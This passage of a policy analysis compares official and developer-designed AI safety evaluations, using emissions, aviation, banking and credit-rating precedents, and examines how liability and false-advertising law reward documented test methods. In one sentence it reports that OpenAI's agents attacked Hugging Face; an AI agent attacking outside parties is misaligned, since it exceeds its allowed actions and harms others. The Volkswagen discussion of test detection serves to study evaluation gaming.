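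The EU responded by adding a test on real roads for nitrogen oxides, which the European Court of Auditors reports significantly reduced emissions from diesel cars. It also replaced the old laboratory test for carbon dioxide and fuel use with a longer and more demanding one. In 2024 the auditors found that the new laboratory test still overstated the fuel economy of petrol cars by 23 per cent and diesel cars by 18 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024).

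The road test also shows why the pass mark matters as much as the method. The legal limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. For the road test, the EU adopted a temporary limit of 168 milligrams, more than twice the normal limit, instead of the proposed 128. The auditors think the proposed limit would have cut pollution further.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

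The FAA must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives did this work on the FAA's behalf. This used the company's knowledge of its own aircraft, but the people who checked the design for the regulator depended on Boeing for their jobs.

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, and the fleet was grounded in March 2019 and still grounded when a congressional committee published its findings, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Investigators focused on MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

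Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system. Good Morning America quotes the committee's conclusion that this drew less attention to MCAS as a new system and helped Boeing avoid greater FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them to the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that some were about MCAS activating repeatedly.

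The official rules also had a weakness. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, and the safety case for the 737 Max relied on that assumption. It may have been reasonable for pilots who knew the system, but it did not fit the 737 Max because Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from its pilots, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) recounts.

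The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. The head of the FAA had earlier told the committee that the certification system was not broken but could improve.

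The FAA set the rules Boeing had to meet, but how strictly they applied depended on facts and classifications Boeing supplied. AI developers could have similar influence under an official method. For example, if a law required the full pathogen study only for models that "significantly advance" biology capabilities, a developer could avoid the study by classifying its own model as a minor update, without breaking any testing rule.

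### Banks' own risk models

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and the amount depends on how risky their loans are. The Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, offers two ways to calculate the amount. Under the standardised approach, regulators assign a risk weight to each type of asset. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank uses its own models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose.

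Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* estimates that about 100 banks worldwide build their own risk models. A bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does, so its estimates should be more accurate. But a lower estimate of risk lets it hold less capital, which usually makes it more profitable. AI presents a similar choice between a cruder official method and a better-informed one whose author benefits from a low estimate of risk.

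The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) examined how banks calculated the risk of their loans and found considerable variation. Some variation may be justified, because some banks make safer loans than others. Regulators can isolate the effect of the banks' risk models by asking several banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio. Money and Banking reports that the estimates still differed by more than seemed reasonable.

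*Basel Committee may look to floors and fixed parameters* identifies two main causes: a lack of appropriate data and differences in how banks built their models. The problem was especially acute for loans to governments, which rarely default. With few defaults to learn from, a bank has to rely more on its modelling choices, and past losses will seldom reveal that those choices were wrong.

The Basel Committee returned to the subject in its *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), with data from 35 major banks. According to the law firm Orrick, the Committee separated differences in real risk from differences in banks' practices and regulation, and looked for rule changes that would reduce the second kind.

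In 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standardised approaches would give. Suppose, with invented figures, that two banks hold identical loans and must keep capital equal to 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, official method | €10bn | €10bn |
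| Risk-weighted assets, bank's own model | €4bn | €8bn |
| Capital required without the floor | €320m | €640m |
| Risk-weighted assets with the floor | €7.25bn | €8bn |
| Capital required with the floor | €580m | €640m |

The floor reduces the gap between the banks from €320 million to €60 million. Bank B's requirement does not change, because its own estimate is already above the floor. Bank A can still benefit from its model, but the floor limits how much.

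This protection has drawbacks. If Bank A really did hold safer loans, the floor would ignore part of the difference and make accurate modelling less valuable. It also doesn't help when the official method understates a risk. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III*, which compares the EU, UK and US rules, describes implementation of the wider reforms as fragmented. The floor should make banks' results more consistent, but it is much harder to show that it has made banks safer.

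### Credit ratings and FINRA

Private credit rating agencies, rather than regulators or the companies selling bonds, wrote the methods for judging whether a bond was likely to default, and the company selling the bond paid for the rating. As Nguyen and colleagues observe, this model undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis, and it is the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

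Even if credit rating agencies' methods were documented, expert and independent of the bond's seller on paper, each agency still had a commercial reason not to be the strictest. A private verifier of AI models would have the same incentive if developers chose and paid it.

US law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise credit rating agencies but bars it from regulating the substance of their rating methods. The SEC's staffing fits this limited role. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 30 people in its credit ratings office work on registration and examinations, and they found that its budget documents list almost no roles for financial specialists. An office staffed this way can check whether an agency follows its own procedures but would struggle to judge whether those procedures are sound.

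One remedy is to change who chooses and pays the checker. Stein and colleagues cite an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) with pollution auditors in India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is stronger evidence than most case studies because random assignment makes it unlikely that some other difference between the factories caused the improvement. However, the pollution limits stayed the same, so the experiment is evidence about who applies a method rather than who writes it.

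FINRA, the model for several AI proposals, writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and can punish them, so it has more power over them than a rating agency has over a bond's seller. Critics doubt that the public majority on its board is enough to keep it independent, a concern Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift".

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints about FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. These criticisms do not measure how much misconduct FINRA prevents.

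FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG used public records to identify at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG may have an interest in finding misconduct, and FINRA may have had good reasons to proceed slowly. The example still illustrates a risk for AI, where a standards body could adopt a demanding pathogen test and then rarely decide that a model had failed it.

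Government supervision is supposed to catch this. But the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in a 2021 report cited by Stein and colleagues that the SEC could do more to meet its own goals for overseeing FINRA. An agency with few technical staff would probably have the same problem supervising an AI body.

### Which remedies worked

| Case | Who wrote the method | What failed | Remedy |
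|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Public authorities | Cars detected a fixed test | Road tests, checks on cars in use |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA, with much of the work delegated to Boeing | Boeing withheld facts and misclassified a system | Second sensor, proposals to reform certification |
| Bank capital | The larger banks, within official rules | Models gave different answers for the same assets | A floor set by the official method |
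| Credit ratings | Rating agencies | The rated company chose and paid the agency | Supervision of the agencies |

The European road test has the strongest evidence behind it. Traffic, weather and routes vary, so a car is less able to detect that it is being tested. The test also became harder to evade because member states now have to check cars already on the road, independent groups may run their own tests, and the Commission can review national authorities, withdraw approvals and impose penalties. The new laboratory test also improved on the old one, but carmakers could still prepare for it. The comparison between the road and laboratory tests is imperfect because they measure different things.

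Road tests apply only within set boundaries, such as permitted driving conditions, and the European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may design cars to be clean only inside those boundaries. The Court suggests testing outside them too. It also expects the high cost of official tests to limit how many independent groups carry them out.

Repairs to cars already sold achieved less. Manufacturers recalled more than ten million vehicles, but limited data suggested only a small effect on nitrogen oxide emissions. Recalling an AI model with public weights would be harder still, because users could keep their copies.

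Before the 737 MAX could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors. This addressed a known technical fault but not the reason it had gone unnoticed. Addressing that would require Boeing's representatives to report their concerns directly to the FAA, and the FAA to check for itself how Boeing classified a new system.

The road test and the Indian experiment both gave someone outside the company a measurement that the company could not arrange in advance. Both remedies still allowed companies to test. Carmakers continued to test their own vehicles, just as banks under the Basel rules run their own models. This somewhat supports combining official minimum requirements with developers' tests, provided that outsiders can also check a model in ways the developer has not prepared for.

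### Where AI differs

A few developers train the most capable AI models. Stein and colleagues assume six leading firms when estimating market concentration, whereas the Basel study included 35 banks. With so few companies, direct public testing is more affordable, but an unusual result is harder to interpret. If one of six developers reports much less danger than the others, its model may be safer or its method may be weaker.

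Regulators could separate the two by copying the hypothetical portfolios and having every developer apply its own pathogen test to the same open-weight model, which anyone can download. Large differences in the results would then have to come from the tests. No developer would need to show a rival an unreleased model, and the exercise could start before anyone had agreed on a standard. It would show how consistent the tests were, but not which was right.

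Slowness is a greater difficulty. The EU introduced new emission limits for cars about every four or five years from 1992 to 2015. Nine years passed between the 2011 warning about nitrogen oxides and September 2020, when the last of the resulting rules were due to take effect. A similar delay in AI would span many generations of models. But the slow part in Europe was turning a known problem into law, which strengthens the case for a standing body that can add new checks itself.

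Boeing's aircraft also changed much less from month to month than an AI model can, and so do the records and accounts that FINRA's inspectors mostly examine. Nguyen and colleagues add that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. An AI test that drew out detailed instructions for a weapon would produce such information, so an AI body could not publish its evidence as freely as the West Virginia researchers did.

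AI safety differs from these industries most in lacking an agreed measure of harm. Engineers can measure nitrogen oxides in milligrams per kilometre, banks eventually find out which loans default, and aviation regulators have a long record of accidents. Good Morning America reported that an FAA analysis, released by House Democrats in December 2019, estimated that without changes to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years. That estimate is uncertain, but people can understand what it counts and compare it with figures for other aircraft.

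Nobody can produce a comparable figure for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because there is no long record of such attacks from which to estimate a rate, and waiting for one to accumulate would be unacceptable. The West Virginia researchers could measure pollution from the exhaust pipe and show that the official test was wrong. The nearest equivalent for AI is a study of novices working with a harmless organism, and its results still depend on assumptions about who would attack and what they already know.

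This also makes the Basel floor difficult to copy directly, because 72.5 per cent of a danger has no clear meaning. A regulator could use levels instead. If the official pathogen test put a model at a level that required strong safeguards, the developer's own results could justify adding safeguards but not removing the required ones. Developers would gain less from a lenient private test, but they could still find dangers that the official test had missed. The regulator would have to decide where each level begins, with much less evidence than a bank regulator has about loans.

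## How liability favours documented official methods

Even where no law prescribes an evaluation method, the risk of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to use an official one. After an accident, the victims' lawyers will examine how the company tested its model. If the company followed a published official method, it can point to that method instead of having to defend a test it designed itself. How much this helps depends on the law where the victims sue.

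### What a court asks after harm

Many US claims of this kind would allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A developer can't determine from that phrase how many novices to recruit for a pathogen test. A jury may have to decide, with help from expert witnesses, years after the developer made the choice.

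Suppose someone uses a model to make a pathogen and the victims' families sue. The developer tested 20 novices in each group, found no significant effect and released the model. If it designed the study itself, its lawyers have to defend the sample size, the tasks, the elicitation and the pass mark. The families' expert can explain that such a small study would probably miss a doubling in the success rate. An old email from an employee asking for a larger study could be very damaging. If the developer instead followed an official method that specified 20 novices per group, the expert has to persuade the jury that a public body was wrong too. Much of the argument would then be about whether the developer followed the instructions, which good records can settle.

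An official method can also help the families. If the method called for testing 200 novices and the developer tested only 20, the developer would have to explain why it did less than a public body advised. A voluntary method can therefore put pressure on companies that never agreed to use it.

Part of the advantage comes from documentation rather than from who wrote the method. A developer could gain some of that advantage by recording its own method, and the reasons for each choice, before running the test. But the families could still argue that the developer chose a method that suited its own interests.

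Following an official method helps to show only that the testing was careful. A developer that ran the test properly, got an alarming result and released the model without safeguards would have produced strong evidence against itself. Testing for a particular misuse also makes it harder for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, which is a common defence when a third person caused the harm deliberately.

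### Compliance and custom in US law

US law gives more weight to breaking a safety rule than to obeying one. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, covers claims about a product's design or warnings. Under this section, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury can count that in the company's favour but may still find the product defective.

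Section 4 covers only statutes and regulations, so a voluntary method from NIST or ISO would not qualify, although a court could still treat it as evidence of good practice. Lawyers also dispute whether an AI model is a product at all. Even if a regulation prescribed the pathogen test, passing it would be little help to a developer whose model had broken into a hospital's computers, because the test concerns a different risk.

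A developer might argue instead that its test was as good as any other in the industry. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals case, shows the limits of that argument. Two tugboats without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm off the US east coast. Only one line of tugs routinely supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

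The same reasoning would apply if all the leading developers ran pathogen studies that were too small. It also suggests that a standard from SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would protect its members less than one from a public body. Claimants could describe SAFA's standard as the custom of the companies they were suing.

Federal approval can give a company much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating a patient's blocked artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale, and a federal statute barred states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones. The Supreme Court decided that a jury verdict against the design would amount to such a requirement, so the patient's state-law claims failed. Patients can still sue under state law if a company broke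 the federal requirements.

That protection followed a close official review, on which the Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that the agency had cleared because it was similar to one already on sale. Reviews of that kind took about 20 hours on average. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, evaluates AI models by agreement and does not license them, so its tests do not give developers protection comparable to that in *Riegel*. Congress could create an approval system that did, but it would have to decide how much scrutiny to require in return. A 1,200-hour review would take a team of ten three full weeks per model.

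### The EU's product liability rules

In the EU, people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the company was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates these rules and counts software as a product. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original date of 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

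A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since outsiders would struggle to prove this about an AI model, the directive gives them some help. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

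- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product did not comply with mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

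Developers therefore have reason to keep good test records. A developer that had followed an official method could show the court what it tested, how hard it tried and what it found. One with poor notes on an improvised test would find it harder to rebut a presumption against it. The AI Act may strengthen the incentive, because a claimant could argue that the Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models is a mandatory safety requirement. If a harmonised standard existed, a developer that followed it could rely on the presumption of conformity in reply.

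The directive's defences give less protection to a company that followed an official method. A company is not liable if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. This defence would help a manufacturer that was legally required to include a dangerous feature. But a weak test usually misses a fault rather than causing it, and a developer could hardly claim that the law required it to rely on a voluntary standard.

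A company also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. What the company itself knew does not matter. A clean result on an official pathogen test would be some evidence for this defence, but a published paper describing a better test could defeat it. The company may not be able to rely on what people knew at launch, because later knowledge also counts while it still controls the product, for instance through software updates. Developers therefore have a reason to keep up with the best methods available, which may be newer than the official one.

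The European Union forbids national laws and contracts from limiting a company's liability to an injured person under the directive. Member states therefore cannot add a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company for following a specified procedure. The company also cannot pay less because a third party, such as a criminal who misused its model, contributed to the damage.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of non-professional data. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used these rules after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave some models with public weights outside its scope.

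### How California's safe harbour shrank

Some US legislators wanted to offer developers more certainty than negligence law does. The first draft of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let private bodies chosen by the state's Attorney General certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone, certification would have been a complete defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

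The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected with the example of a company that puts certified software in a fleet of self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee added that such companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

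A coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that the defence depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury, so a developer would still have been protected while its certifier was withdrawing the certificate. Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of trial lawyers, argued that courts could already give a company credit for meeting good standards. Its members earn their living from lawsuits, but the argument is strong because it implies that a complete defence matters most when the standard is poor.

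The bill's author, Senator McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection, and later versions removed it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June 2026 version. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

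| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | No defence or presumption; missing a state standard does not by itself create liability |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive; missing a standard does not by itself create liability |

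The May 2025 presumption was much weaker than the original defence. A claimant in a negligence case must already prove carelessness, so a presumption of care that contrary evidence can overcome may add little protection.

An audit against a standard identified under the enacted law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is close to the Restatement's position on complying with regulations, so almost nothing remains of the original protection. Developers still gain some assurance that a jury can hear about their audits.

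A developer's own published method could also be recognised and gain that advantage. When the state agency draws up its criteria, it must consider standards from AI companies and auditors as well as from government and standards organisations. The agency has until January 2028 to set up the system.

### Protection for verified companies and for verifiers

Connecticut's pilot scheme offers verified companies what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases, but this support is narrow. According to the state's bill analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), a company can present its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the case concerns a risk that the state had approved the verifier to assess. A company could not, for example, use a certificate about self-harm in a case about a pathogen.

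A company cannot use evidence of the verification if it acted recklessly or wilfully, materially misled the verifier, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. If the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence. An earlier Connecticut proposal, part of SB 5, would have given AI users who followed approved guidelines some protection against state privacy and unfair-trade laws, according to a Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026).

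The verifier will largely determine the method that earns this support. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each organisation that applies to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets. The state's main control appears to be its power to approve or reject applicants, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the state as setting the risk standards. Official methods still have an indirect advantage, because applicants are expected to explain how their methods fit with guidance from bodies such as NIST and ISO. The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031, so courts will not see this evidence for some time.

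Kalkar and colleagues report that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would protect the verifiers themselves from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a small evaluation company, which could not pay a billion-dollar claim, might refuse to assess dangerous models at all. But the immunity would also cover a verifier that carelessly approved a study with too few novices. If developers chose and paid their verifiers, the threat of losing a licence might be the only deterrent to such carelessness. Congress could instead protect verifiers only when they follow a method from an independent standards body, which would give verifiers their own reason to prefer official methods.

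The White House's Super Intelligence Force is also considering whether and how current liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

### When a safe harbour weakens care

A company that gets enough legal protection from an official test may use it even if its own test is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could cause $1 billion of harm. The chance of that harm depends on how many faults the company finds and repairs before release, and the company's own test finds more of them than the official one:

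| | Company's own test | Official test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Expected harm | $5 million | $8 million |
| Chance of losing in court after the harm | 60% | 20% |
| Expected liability | $3 million | $1.6 million |

Switching to the official test reduces the company's expected liability by $1.4 million and raises expected harm by $3 million, so the expected loss that victims bear without compensation rises from $2 million to $6.4 million.

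In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand suggested that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that measure, the company should keep its own test if the extra cost is below $3 million, but the safe harbour rewards it for dropping the test.

A safe harbour therefore weakens care when the official test leaves more danger than the company's own test, but the legal protection still lowers the company's expected liability. If *p* is the chance of harm and *q* is the chance of then losing in court, expected liability is *p* × *q* × $1 billion. Switching to the official test reduces it only if *p* × *q* falls, which happens here when the chance of losing with the official test is below 37.5 per cent.

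If a developer's own test were worse than the official one and left a 1.2 per cent chance of harm, switching to the official test would reduce expected harm from $12 million to $8 million. The safe harbour can therefore improve testing at careless companies but worsen it at careful ones.

Protection can also discourage a company from doing more than the official test requires. Suppose a second test would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent. Expected harm would fall by $4 million, far more than the test costs. But if the company had a 20 per cent chance of losing in court, its expected liability would fall by only $0.8 million, and it would save money by skipping the test. With a 60 per cent chance, its expected liability would fall by $2.4 million, so the test would pay for itself. Under a complete defence like the one in the first draft of SB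 813, the company's liability would be zero with or without the second test.

The example leaves out companies' concern for their reputation, customers and regulators, which can make a developer careful even when it expects to win in court. It also ignores legal fees and assumes that damages equal the full harm.

### Limiting the protection

Supporters of official methods can answer that the law should treat these methods as a minimum. Section 4 of the Restatement treats regulations this way, so a company that complies must still take any further precautions that reasonable care requires. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the first draft of SB 813 set a maximum instead, because a developer had to do only enough to stay certified. Treating official methods as a minimum preserves the incentive to do more, but it gives companies less certainty, because they may have to explain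 in court why they didn't.

A rebuttable presumption is a compromise whose effect depends on how easily claimants can overcome it. Suppose that, in the example, it reduces a company's chance of losing from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, rather than to 20 per cent. The careful company would have no reason to switch, because its expected liability would be $3.6 million with the official test and $3 million with its own. The careless company would still switch, because its expected liability would fall from $7.2 million to $3.6 million. Moderate protection can therefore attract companies that need a better test without leading the others to abandon theirs. A legislature would not know any of these probabilities, so it could not calculate the right strength this precisely.

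The law can also withdraw protection from a company that knew about a danger and did nothing. Connecticut comes close to this by excluding companies that act recklessly or ignore required corrections. Suppose the company in the example has used the official test, then learns of a fault that the test missed. A $1 million repair would reduce the chance of harm to 0.4 per cent. If the company ignores the fault, it loses its protection and faces expected liability of $4.8 million. If it makes the repair, it keeps its protection and expects to pay $1.8 million, including the repair, so it would choose to make it.

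But if the company had never discovered the fault, it would expect to pay only $1.6 million. It is slightly better off not knowing, which is the incentive that worried the California committee. One solution is to withdraw protection both for dangers the company knew about and for those a reasonable developer would have found. Courts would then have to decide how hard a reasonable developer looks, which is the uncertainty the safe harbour was meant to remove. Another solution is for the official method to require a search for new dangers, such as open-ended attacks on the model before release and monitoring afterwards.

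These adjustments do little when the harm is larger than the company's ability to pay. If a pathogen caused $1 trillion of damage, a developer with assets of $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of it. Whichever test it used, and even if it were certain to lose in court, that developer would have much less reason to prevent the harm than the full damage would justify. For dangers on that scale, a legislature would need to rely mainly on duties that apply before release.

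## How rules against false claims favour documented methods

Rules against false claims apply as soon as a company describes its product to the public, whereas a lawsuit over harm can be brought only after the harm occurs. The rules can therefore affect how a developer tests a model that has never hurt anyone. They also cover developers that no law requires to test their models, if those developers make public claims about safety.

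Suppose a developer announces, "Our model passed its safety tests." In the pathogen example, the same model passes under one pass mark and fails under another, and a study with only 20 novices per group would probably find no significant effect. Until the developer states its method, the announcement is neither true nor false, because "passed" could mean that the model met either pass mark or that a small study found no significant effect.

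The law does not excuse a claim for being vague. Regulators ask what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, and many readers would take a vague claim about a safety test to mean that the model is safe. A developer can protect itself by making a narrower claim that it can prove from its records, stating how many novices took part, what tools the model had and what result would have counted as a failure. Rules against false claims can therefore reward developers for documenting their evaluation methods, even if the rules never mention those methods.

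### Official tests for refrigerators and cars

US law on household appliances goes further by specifying whose method a company must use. A refrigerator uses less electricity in a cool room, or if nobody opens the door, so a manufacturer that chose its own test conditions could honestly advertise a very low figure. Under section 6293 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Test procedures*, the Secretary of Energy prescribes the tests. Once a procedure applies to a product, manufacturers and sellers may not make a written or broadcast claim about its energy use, efficiency or energy cost unless the product has been tested by that procedure and the claim "fairly discloses the results of such testing". A manufacturer therefore can't run the official test and then advertise a better figure from its own laboratory.

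The Secretary must publish a proposed procedure and give the public at least 60 days to comment. The test, which NIST helps develop, must measure energy use over a representative period of average use without being unduly burdensome. Private bodies wrote many of the procedures, which are official in the sense that the government has adopted them. The showerhead test, for example, comes from a mechanical engineers' association, and if the association revises it through the recognised process, the Secretary must normally adopt the revision.

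When a test procedure changes, the statute gives companies 180 days before their claims must rest on the new one. If the new procedure changes the measured efficiency of existing products, the Secretary must also adjust the legal limit. To do this, the Secretary runs the new test on a sample of products that only just met the old limit, and their average result becomes the new limit. An AI regulator that replaced its pathogen test could do the same with models close to the old pass mark, so that changing the test did not change how much risk the public bears.

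Parts of this would transfer badly to AI. Refrigerator tests should measure average use, but the danger from an AI model comes mostly from its worst users. The statute requires a review of each procedure only once every seven years. It also lets the Secretary decline to write a procedure if no adequate one is possible, which might be the case for some AI risks today.

Advice on car advertising is less strict. In its guide to fuel-economy claims, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2017), which enforces US consumer protection law, advises advertisers to disclose the official Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates when they base a claim on them. Advertisers may cite a different test if they also give the EPA-derived figure and describe the other test. An earlier FTC notice listed the details to include, such as the test's source, the driving conditions and the vehicle's configuration.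 An apparently older text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guide Concerning Fuel Economy Advertising for New Automobiles*, told advertisers to give the official figure "substantially more prominence".

The guide also covers vague praise. In an example reprinted by the US advertisers' association, ANA (2024), an advertisement says that a car "gets great mileage". Readers are likely to think its mileage beats that of all or almost all other cars, but its EPA estimates are only slightly better than average, so the advertiser cannot support the claim. The FTC can compare this praise with an official figure, but no such figure exists for the claim "our model is safe".

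The car approach suits AI better than the appliance approach. A developer's own test may find a danger that the official test misses, and an appliance-style rule would prevent the developer from publishing a figure from its own test. European carmakers' official carbon dioxide figures were far too low by 2016, and such a rule would have stopped a company from advertising a more realistic figure measured on the road.

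### Deception and substantiation

Most products have no official test, so general law governs claims about them. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

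Companies also have a separate duty of substantiation, which requires them to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Even a true claim can break the law if the company was guessing. How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If a company advertises a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", it must have at least that much.

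This last rule matters for the developer's announcement because "passed its safety tests" implies that tests support the claim. Experts would probably not accept a study with 20 novices per group, given how much harm a pathogen could do. The developer would also need dated records, since the FTC asks what evidence the developer had when it made the claim.

None of this requires an official method, though one can help. Under the light bulb rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), manufacturers had to base claims about brightness and lifetime on competent and reliable scientific tests, and the FTC said it would accept tests that followed named protocols from a lighting engineers' society. A manufacturer that followed the protocol knew in advance that its kind of evidence was good enough, which no AI developer can know about a pathogen study today.

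Consumer law has a gap for the most serious dangers. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not care how well it helps novices grow a pathogen, and the people at risk may never have used the chatbot. The FTC usually presumes that explicit claims are material, but it has a stronger case when customers themselves rely on the claim, as they did in the next two cases.

### Two AI companies and their numbers

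Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) reports that the company advertised "critical" and "severe" rates below 0.001 per cent for hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries.

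The advertised rate means little without a definition. If it is per summary, up to 54 of the 5.4 million summaries could contain a critical error. If it is per statement, and each summary has 40 statements (an invented figure), there could be up to 2,160 critical errors. Someone also has to decide which errors are critical. Even then, by the 3/*n* rule from earlier, the company would need about 300,000 independent checks without a critical error to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

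The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about its products. The settlement lets the company keep advertising metrics if it discloses what each one means and how it calculates it. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that Pieces could instead hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the terms bar unsubstantiated claims and run for five years. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's limits and risks.

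The case did not establish that the rate was wrong. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. State law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the company says it paid none, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The terms still show what Texas wanted when it doubted a safety figure, and they did not include an official test.

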